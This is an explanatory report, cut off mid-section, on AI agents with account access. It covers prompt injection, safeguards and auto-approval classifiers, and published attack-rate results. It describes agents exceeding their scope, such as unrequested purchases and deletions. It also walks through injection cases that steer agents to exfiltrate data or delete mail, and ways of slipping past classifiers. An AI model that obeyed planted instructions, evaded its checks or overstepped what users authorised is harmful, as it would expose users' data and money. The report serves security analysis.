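# Whether AI agents that act on people's accounts can be made safe enough for everyday use, and what limited rollouts are for

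## What account access gives an agent, and what "safe enough" would mean

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools that let it take actions such as clicking, typing, sending or buying. An agent with account access can also read or act in a person's own accounts, such as their email, their calendar or a shop that has their card on file. In 2025 and 2026 such agents became consumer products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, includes one in most of its paid plans. Anthropic offers one for the Chrome browser to everyone who pays for its Claude models. Meta's Muse, out since September 2026, has had more than 2.5 million downloads, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*.

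People disagree about whether ordinary users should let AI agents act on their accounts. Developers admit that some risk remains and rely on layers of safeguards to keep it small. Many security researchers doubt that anyone can secure software that reads strangers' text and acts on its owner's behalf, and several large US banks have begun to block agents. Developers often start with a limited rollout, a release restricted by number of users, price tier, country or function, and widen it later. Much of the disagreement depends on what an agent can do inside an account and how much harm is acceptable.

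### How an agent works

An agent reads the request and any other information it currently has, plans a step, acts, and reads the result, then repeats this loop until the task looks finished. Agents often read websites through screenshots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since replaced, explains that the model used screenshots of a browser window to click buttons and fill out forms.

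Suppose someone asks an agent to book a haircut on Thursday. The model receives the request and a screenshot of the salon's booking page, and it outputs an instruction to click the three o'clock slot. Ordinary software performs the click and returns a new screenshot, which shows a form requiring a phone number the user never mentioned. The agent can look one up in the user's contacts, ask for one, or give up, and the user may not learn which it did.

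In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace much of the security problem to this gap. The user names a goal and the agent picks the operations. Two routes to the same goal can touch different data and services, so permission for one may not cover the other. They distinguish a permission, which allows a specific kind of operation, from an approval, which is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step. They also point out that finishing the task does not prove that the agent stayed within its scope, meaning what the user authorised it to do.

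### Four ways into an account

The most direct way to give an agent account access is through the browser where the user is already logged in. An extension such as Claude in Chrome works in the user's own tabs, so it can reach any site with a live login, and its clicks look to the site like the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and criticizes it because outside services cannot detect it. The limits on the agent come mainly from the developer's software. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one mode in which Claude asks before each action, one in which an automatic check mostly replaces the user's approval, and one with no checks. It also lists actions that require explicit approval in every mode, such as permanent deletion, and others that it rules out, such as purchases. A user can revoke a site's standing permission in the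 extension's settings, log out of the site, or remove the extension. Because the agent takes screenshots, anything visible in a tab it is working in becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* therefore suggests a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which is sensible but gives up some of the convenience of using existing logins.

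Sharing a password gives an agent more access. Google tells its account holders never to do it, because an outside app with the password has full access to the account. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem for banks: an agent that logs in as the customer has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. To take the access back, the user has to change the password and end any open sessions. The password manager 1Password offers a middle option, which it extended to several agents in October 2026. Once the user approves, the service fills in the login itself, for that session only, and the model never receives the password. Once logged in, the agent can still order the wrong product or book the wrong holiday, as Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* notes.

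With an authorised connection, the user signs in with the account provider, such as Google, which gives the developer a digital key that works only for certain operations. Google defines several levels of access for Gmail. One lets an app read messages but not change anything (read-only access), another lets it send mail without reading any, a wider one covers reading, writing and sending, and the widest adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google enforces these limits, so an agent cannot exceed them even if it is deceived. The developer can add its own rules within them. Claude's Gmail connection allows it to send mail, but according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks the user before sending each message by default. The exception is Auto mode, where an automatic check decides and "can miss risky actions". The key can also identify both the user and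 the agent, which leaves a record of who did what. The user can end the connection from Claude's settings or from their Google account, but Google warns that an app may keep whatever it has already copied. Anthropic stores retrieved mail with the chat, so the user has to delete the chat to delete that copy.

The last route is a computer in the cloud that holds the user's logins. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that starts with no logins. When it reaches a sign-in page, it pauses and the user types the password into a form that, OpenAI says, the model cannot see. OpenAI does not keep the password, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires. The agent can therefore gain access to more accounts as it is used. Because the browser runs in the cloud, a task can continue after the user shuts the laptop. ChatGPT is supposed to ask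 before making a payment, a booking or any other change that would be hard to undo. Clearing the cloud browser's cookies signs it out. Muse also works on a cloud computer but stores the passwords themselves, as a reviewer found when handing over an Amazon login for TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*. Meta says the agent cannot access the vault where they are kept.

Only the authorised connection lets the company that runs the account set limits specifically for the agent. On the other three routes, the user relies mostly on the agent's developer to restrain it, and the developer's safeguards partly depend on the same kind of model that might be going wrong.

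### Three kinds of failure

A third party can hijack the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read in order to turn it against its user. In Anthropic's example, a shared to-do list contains invisible text telling Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and paste them into the document. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's list as input to interpret, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions have authority. OpenAI has conceded that this weakness may never disappear entirely.

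An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misunderstanding the request or exceeding its scope. NZ Herald reported in 2025 that Amanda Williamson, AI director at Deloitte in New Zealand, asked an agent from the company Perplexity to order the ingredients for a pavlova. She expected it to show her the final order, but it tried to buy the groceries with a card saved on the supermarket's site, and failed only because the card was out of date. Confirmation requests help, but an agent can fail to make them. In OpenAI's own tests of its 2025 agent, the same article says, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it.

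An agent can also harm someone else while doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose a woman emails a friend about her divorce, and the friend asks an agent to summarise the week's mail. The woman's email is now on a technology company's servers. Williamson argues that a person who opens an inbox to an agent decides for everyone who has ever written to it. Asking the user for approval doesn't protect the woman, since the user would say yes, and neither does better detection of attacks.

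### Why email is a special case

Most online accounts let customers reset a forgotten password by email, so anyone who can read the inbox can get into many other accounts, perhaps including the bank. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope (which has an interest in the subject), gives this reason for ranking email ahead of passwords and payment details in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*.

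OpenAI's help page for its earlier agent describes such an attack. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. On a web page, the agent reads a planted comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and submit it to a malicious site. The agent can do this without permission to send or delete mail, so read-only access gives less protection than the name suggests if the agent can also browse the web. OpenAI describes the general pattern as a source, meaning a way for an attacker to influence the system, combined with a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An inbox is an unusually good source because anyone who knows the address can write to it.

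### Expected loss

No agent will be free of failures, and neither is a person doing the same errands. A workable meaning of "safe enough" is that the expected loss from using the agent is smaller than the benefit, for the people who bear the loss. The expected loss over a year is

tasks × chance of failure per task × loss per failure,

worked out for each kind of failure and then added up.

Take some invented numbers. A user gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year. One task in 10,000 brings it into contact with hostile content, 1% of those attacks succeed (that 1% is the attack success rate, the figure developers most often publish), and each success costs $2,000. Then

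1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × $2,000 = $2 a year.

The agent also makes mistakes of its own in one task out of 2,000, at $50 each:

1,000 × 1/2,000 × $50 = $25 a year.

The total is $27. If each task saved one minute, the user would gain almost 17 hours, so the trade would be worthwhile for anyone who values an hour at more than about $1.60. In this example, plain mistakes cost over twelve times as much as attacks, and cutting the attack success rate tenfold would save the user $1.80.

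Now give the agent to a million such users. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of a hijacking in a year, which makes 1,000 hijackings and $2 million in losses, along with half a million ordinary mistakes. Someone who looks at the $27 and someone who looks at the 1,000 victims can disagree completely about whether to release the product while accepting every number in the calculation. (A pilot with 1,000 users, at the same rates, should expect one hijacking in a year and could easily see none.)

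The least reliable input is probably the assumption that one task in 10,000 contains hostile content, because attackers choose that rate. If the victim's loss is the attacker's gain, each hostile message an agent reads is worth $20 on average to whoever planted it, and an email costs almost nothing to send. A successful product would attract more of these messages. If one task in 100 contained hostile content, the expected loss would rise from $2 to $200.

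We lack real values for most of these inputs. According to reports in October 2026, US banks had found agents inside customer accounts, some of them apparently attempting more than the customer had asked. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money, but this is weak evidence at best that agents are safe, since banks typically spot and stop such transactions.

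### What the average hides

Some losses, such as a stranger copying a medical letter, cannot be undone or sensibly priced. Averaging them with refundable losses, such as a $50 purchase, makes the result look better than it should. OpenAI's stated goal, which does not rely on an average, is that potentially dangerous actions, or transmissions of sensitive information, should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards. This is a useful standard for irreversible steps, but a confirmation request is an effective safeguard only if the user reads it, and users may not read the fiftieth one in a week carefully.

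Someone also has to decide whose losses the formula counts. The user saves hours and the correspondent doesn't, so a calculation done for the user alone can come out positive even though the woman with the divorce is worse off and never had the chance to refuse.

The average loss is also the same whether failures happen one at a time or all together. If the million users fail independently, there will be 1,000 hijackings a year, give or take a few dozen. But they all run the same model behind the same safeguards, so one attack could work on everyone. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody finds such an attack, the expected loss is still $2 per user, but most years would have no hijackings and a rare year would have a million, with losses of $2 billion. Neither extreme is realistic, but shared software makes simultaneous failures more likely, and so does shared infrastructure.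 Hindustan Times reports that an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud machine, including their emails and files.

### Compared with what?

People already put up with risks to their accounts, and an argument for agents usually leans on one of those.

One possible standard for "safe enough" is the human assistant, whom many busy people trust with their inbox and a credit card. Either an assistant or an agent might book the wrong flight, but agents also fail in ways that people don't. An assistant who opened a stranger's message saying "forward every email to this email address" would not mistake it for an order from the boss, while Bhargava says that an agent can't always tell the difference. Agents can also repeat an action far more often than a person would. The restaurant booking service Resy banned a New York venture capitalist after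 his agent, Instinct, queried it "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to CNN.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords. By that comparison, an agent is safe enough if it falls for tricks no more often than its user would. But the agent's exposure to tricks mostly adds to the user's, rather than replacing it as this standard assumes. The user still reads mail, and the agent visits pages that the user would never have opened.

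Card fraud is the most reassuring comparison, since cardholders live with it and seldom pay for it. But the comparison holds only if the loss is money, someone will refund it, and everyone can tell an authorised payment from an unauthorised one. The last condition is already weakening. Visa told NZ Herald in 2025 that its zero-liability policy still covers genuinely unauthorised transactions, but that storing payment details and enrolling in an AI service may count as consent to future purchases. Under that reading, Williamson might have had to pay for her pavlova. The dispute between the banks and the makers of agents now includes who bears such losses.

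## Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 testers to every paid plan

Anthropic took its browser extension from an invitation-only test to a general release in exactly a year and published attack figures at each stage. Because Anthropic built almost every limit on the extension, much of the argument over whether it is safe enough depends on what those figures prove.

### The pilot

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* called this a research preview, meaning a limited rollout of an unfinished product, and asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. Claude could not open financial sites, adult sites or sites with pirated content. It needed the user's approval before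 publishing, buying anything or sharing personal data. Users could also switch on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude worked without asking for approval, though some safeguards remained for highly sensitive actions.

Anthropic ran all its attack tests in the autonomous mode. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded across 123 test cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails after an email that claimed to be from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out and said no further confirmation was necessary. The new safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic also tried four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as form fields hidden in a page's code and instructions in a tab's title. On that small set, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

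The software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) and doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely. The figure applies only to attacks, which most web pages don't contain, and only when the user lets the extension take risky steps without approval. But approvals protect users only if they pay attention, and Willison did not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to judge these risks well. SiliconANGLE (2025) raised the same worry about the pilot, calling it "automation bias", people's tendency to stop paying attention to what a machine asks them.

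Anthropic said it released Claude in Chrome anyway because its own tests could not reproduce what people really ask for, which sites they visit, or what malicious content looks like in practice. It wanted examples of real attacks and real misbehaviour to train its defences on. It also said it wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before it widened access.

### An attacker with 100 tries

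Three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and relabelled it a beta. It also had a new test, in which an automated attacker called "Best-of-N" tried and combined many techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack was adaptive, meaning it changed in response to the defence it met. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against four Claude models.

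| Model | No safeguards | Pilot's safeguards | November's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic cited the progress shown in the last column as a reason for the wider release. The middle column shows that the pilot's safeguards were less effective against the new attacker. In August, they had halved the attacks' success rate. Against the new attacker, they cut it by less than a quarter for every model, and by only about a twentieth for Opus 4.5.

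These are also rates per attempt, and a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about three out of four environments. The true share is probably lower, because successful attacks tend to cluster where a model is weak, but Anthropic's post does not give it. Anthropic said that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

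The attack success rate kept falling. Anthropic's safety guide for the extension puts it below 0.08% for a later model, Opus 4.8, in an internal test that also combines attack techniques known to work. The guide adds that the chance of an attack is still "non-zero".

### How the defences work

Suppose a user asks Claude to draft replies to emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. By August 2026, Anthropic had three defences against this attack.

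Anthropic trains Claude on a library of attacks collected from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It plants instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for spotting and refusing them, even when they look official or urgent. Whenever a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library for the next round of training. After this training, Claude may ignore the hidden text. OpenAI also trains its browser agent against an automated attacker.

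A detector called a probe may help by scanning whatever comes back when Claude opens a page or an email. When it finds a likely attack, the system attaches a warning that Claude should treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. The hostile text still reaches Claude, so the probe works only if it detects the attack and Claude heeds the warning.

The newest defence is automatic approval. A separate model, called the classifier, compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request, and allows or blocks it without asking the user. The extension uses the same mechanism as "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own remarks so that Claude cannot persuade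 the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes web pages and emails so that an attacker cannot address the classifier directly. Every action that reaches the classifier gets a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons step by step before deciding. In the email example, it could compare the request to draft replies with the attempt to forward mail to an unknown address, without needing Claude's reasons for forwarding it. In Claude Code, the decision returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

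Hiding the web content prevents the classifier from identifying where a detail came from. For example, if a user asks Claude to answer the week's invitations and a fake one leads to a form with a field for a home address, filling in that form looks like part of the task. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the content makes the classifier harder to attack.

### How a result ages

By August 2026 the older evaluation was no longer useful. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in that evaluation succeeded against the company's newest models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even with the probes and the classifier switched off. Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*,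 the new test has 129 scenarios, with ten tries at each for every configuration, and uses attacks written against Opus 4.7.

Without added safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. With probes and the classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and says all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

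Opus 4.5 was in both tests, so its results can be compared. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the success rate of attacks against it was 1.4% in the November test and 16.7% in the new one, about twelve times as high. Safeguards prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the old test, but about a twentieth in the new one, which is about the same share that the pilot's safeguards had prevented in November.

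The two figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic ran the new test with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts) and the November test without it. The model that had judged whether each attack succeeded was no longer available, so Anthropic switched to a more capable grading system and reviewed the successful attacks by hand, which produces fewer false positives. The software around the model had also changed. But stronger attacks seem more likely than these changes to explain the increase. Fewer false positives should lower the rate, and @IT reports that Opus 4.5 with probes scored 0.00% when Anthropic reran the old evaluation.

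The extension was no less safe after Anthropic wrote a harder test. The 1.4% figure covered only the attacks known in November 2025, and a user who read it then as the general chance of hijacking would have been too optimistic. The new zeros call for the same caution. The red-teamers wrote their attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, while a real attacker can practise on the current extension. The test therefore mainly shows that the red-teamers' attacks don't carry over to Opus 5 and its safeguards.

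The sample is also too small to rule out successful attacks. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Each scenario was tried ten times, which makes at most 1,290 attempts, and some attacks never reached the model. Treating all 1,290 as independent would lower the limit to about 0.2%, but tries at the same scenario are hardly independent. The evidence of improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is much stronger, because both models faced the same attacks under the same grader.

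As the attack rate fell, Anthropic widened access to Claude in Chrome, which became generally available on every paid plan on 26 August 2026. The pilot had blocked financial sites, but Anthropic's safety guide now lists only adult and pirated-content sites as blocked and says that Claude asks permission before it opens a financial one. However, an undated Anthropic troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites it may block by default. Anthropic is also inconsistent about whether the product is still a beta. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* reported that it was still labelled a beta in the help centre and the Chrome store the next day, and the Anthropic permissions guide describes it as generally available in two of the company's other products and "in beta in the Chrome browser".

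Some users can avoid the problem by giving Claude less access. The same month, Anthropic added a separate browser to Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop*, that browser can't read the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's main one. Anthropic warns that the separate browser carries the same risk of prompt injection, but an agent hijacked there starts with access to fewer accounts.

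### Do people read approval requests?

Automatic approval changed the product more than any of the percentages did. During the pilot, Anthropic described permissions, including the user's approval of high-risk actions, as the first line of defence against prompt injection. The classifier now does most of the approving, and automatic approval is the default in the extension's Cowork side panel. Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reported that Claude would still ask before sharing personal information.

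Anthropic argues that people approve requests by habit. Its first account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither number proves much alone, because most requests are harmless and even a careful person might approve 97% of them. But the same article reports that users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them.

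Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell as they handled more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more.

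Judging roughly from the published counts, having these testers review what the classifier let through would have added almost no protection. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those.

But they had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they valued could break. They were also reading programming commands, whereas a user of the Chrome extension is more likely to see a request to send an email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. In that study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions exceeded its scope.

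Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven. That is far better than the coding testers did, which is unsurprising because the requests were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and some of the excesses were mild. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Excluding that call, participants approved about 32%. But about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, a third let it read their bank transactions, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

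A second group had an automatic reviewer that handled eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the scope. Participants approved 46.1% of these excessive actions, so seeing fewer requests did not appear to make them more careful. A third group wrote rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that those rules sent back to them. Yan cautions that this group saw a different selection of requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling well in control.

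The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, linked 105 of them to a failure of user review. In 80 cases the user had chosen an "always allow" setting, which the study attributes to excessive and uninformative requests. In 31 the request was too uninformative to judge, as when it named a script without showing what the script would do. A request to click "Submit" on a web page could be just as hard to judge.

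*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends two checks that could show whether Chrome users are attentive: planting known errors to see who catches them, and watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. Anthropic's coding experiment used the first, but the company has published no equivalent test or approval rate for the browser extension.

### What the automatic check misses

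If the user isn't checking, the classifier's errors matter more. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of Claude Code actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its scope. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for these real cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

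In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a calendar might find that it has cancelled a meeting with six other people.

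Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of vagueness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling an old computing job when jobs with similar names belonged to other people, and examined 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that the user had not authorised, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Its classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did see and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, the result suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people express themselves, and people asking for help with their email are not always precise.

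The later evidence from Anthropic is more favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks. After Anthropic acted on the findings, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which weakens the comparison.

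The strongest result on prompt injection comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But Trajectory Labs connected the models to a browser with its own software and did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. It had also developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, so its result has the same weakness as the zero success rates Anthropic reported.

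On the day the extension became generally available, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs. The sample is tiny, but a few successes are enough to show that someone who designs an attack around the current defence can do far better than a fixed set of attacks written for an older model.

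Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, had by then accepted Anthropic's argument that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm if someone triggered them.

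Automatic approval removes little human oversight for people who were already approving actions without reviewing them, and they are probably safer now. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. That person can return to manual approval, but anyone who never opens the settings will keep the default. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November.

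Automatic approval also adds to the danger that one attack works on everyone at once, because copies of the same classifier, unlike people, all miss the same things. If an attacker sent the same trick to 1,000 users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, more than 100 would refuse it, and some would complain. An attack the classifier misses could work on nearly all 1,000 users, and perhaps none would notice.

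### Flaws in the extension itself

Prompt injection tests measure whether hostile text can mislead Claude. They don't cover ordinary bugs in the software around it, and outside researchers have found several.

The security company Koi reported one flaw in December 2025. Anthropic fixed it by tightening the extension's check on which web address a message came from, according to The Hacker News (2026). Another company, LayerX, found that any other extension in the same browser could feed instructions to Claude, even one with no special permissions. CyberScoop reported that LayerX used the flaw to share files from Google Drive, send emails as the user and copy private source code. LayerX says Anthropic's fix was only partial and the attack still worked afterwards.

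Manifold Security reported two more flaws in May 2026. One let another extension start certain Claude tasks by faking a click. TechRadar reports that Manifold found both flaws still present in the version released on 7 July, after eight updates. According to Techlicious, Anthropic had closed both reports, saying that it already had an internal report of the fake clicks and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the other flaw. Independent researchers dispute the second point.

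The attacks through another extension only work if the user has already installed a malicious one, which should limit the number of victims. But they could also weaken the newest defence, a classifier that checks whether an action matches what the user asked for. If a malicious extension can make its own instruction look like the user's, the action will appear to match.

### What happened to the pilot users

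Anthropic ran the pilot because its own tests could not reproduce real browsing. Yet when it announced general availability a year later, all the figures it gave came from tests. It has not published the rate of real incidents among pilot users, how many hostile pages and emails Claude encountered, how often Claude exceeded its scope, or how many harmful actions users stopped by refusing approval.

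The number of hostile pages and emails testers encountered would be especially valuable, because no laboratory test can supply that part of an estimate of expected loss. But a thousand users are too few to reveal rare events reliably, and these were trusted volunteers using computers without sensitive material, with financial sites blocked. Their rate would probably understate the risk to a subscriber who now uses the extension with their bank's website open in another tab.

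Anthropic must have some of this information, since it says its attack library draws on "real-world monitoring". It has not said how many of those attacks reached actual users, how many succeeded, or what harm they did.

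## ChatGPT's browser agents: why OpenAI says prompt injection may never be solved

OpenAI's attack figures have fallen steeply, like Anthropic's. Yet in December 2025, eleven months after releasing its first browser agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A rate can keep falling without reaching zero, and people disagree about whether a small permanent risk is tolerable in an agent with account access.

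### From Operator to Atlas

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked and typed in a remote browser to do things like order groceries or book a table. At first, only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *Operator System Card* (2025), outside testers had instructions to avoid real-world harm, and some worked on mock websites and emails, so they might have missed the worst risks. OpenAI wanted to watch a small group of real users before giving more people access.

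ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025 and reached far more people, because subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got it too. It combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool and connections to services such as Google Drive. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. According to the encyclopedia entry *ChatGPT Atlas*, anyone could browse with it for free, but only paying subscribers could switch on "agent mode", in which ChatGPT operates the browser. The agent could use any account the user was logged in to in Atlas, unless the user chose a logged-out mode.

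OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for February 2026 describe an update that made the agent less "lazy" and more likely to work through large jobs, such as hundreds of emails. This helps someone with a full inbox, but the agent also reads more messages from strangers in each task.

Atlas is no longer a separate product. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as its last day, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes a reshuffle in which OpenAI cut side projects to compete with Anthropic, so security doesn't seem to have been the reason. The desktop app also supports account logins, so the risk remains there.

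### Mistakes, confirmations and planted instructions

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator 100 tasks like those it expected from users. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could easily be reversed within minutes, but five were hard to reverse, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm actions removed about 90% of the risk from mistakes. If that estimate is right, one hard-to-reverse error would remain in every 200 tasks, or five a year for someone who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year. The sample is small and the model is old, but this rate is ten times the one in the worked example of expected loss above.

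Across 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, and ChatGPT agent's overall score was about the same. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lists ChatGPT agent's results for the most serious actions separately. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These tests measured the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show what it does after a planted instruction has caused it to treat the user's approval as already given.

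OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios in which planted instructions had worked on earlier versions of the model. Operator followed the instructions in 23% of them, down from 62% without safeguards, and OpenAI judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. A separate monitor paused the agent when the screen seemed to contain an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from testers' sessions and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for every real one, and many would learn to click through them.

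The monitor's 99% catch rate was also very recent. After testers found new attacks in a single session, OpenAI raised the rate from 79% to 99% within a day. The repair was impressively quick, but an attacker with a new technique could use it before OpenAI updates the monitor.

ChatGPT agent had a more detailed test. When it read web pages as text, it ignored 99.5% of the instructions planted in a set of artificial examples. The table shows how often the model, without monitors or confirmations, resisted attacks in its visual browser, which works from screenshots. By then, OpenAI had run Operator on two models, GPT-4o and the newer o3.

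| Attack in the visual browser | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Stealing data the agent has to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the latest Operator at ignoring stray instructions but somewhat worse at protecting data. When an attack told it to fetch something private, such as a password reset code, it failed one time in three. OpenAI released it to a much larger group anyway and relied on other safeguards to catch what the model missed. One was "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user stops watching. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that attackers couldn't steal information from it.

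### The resignation letter

Two months after Atlas came out, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company tries to find attacks before criminals do. OpenAI had built an automated attacker, a language model that learns to hijack the browser agent through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success).

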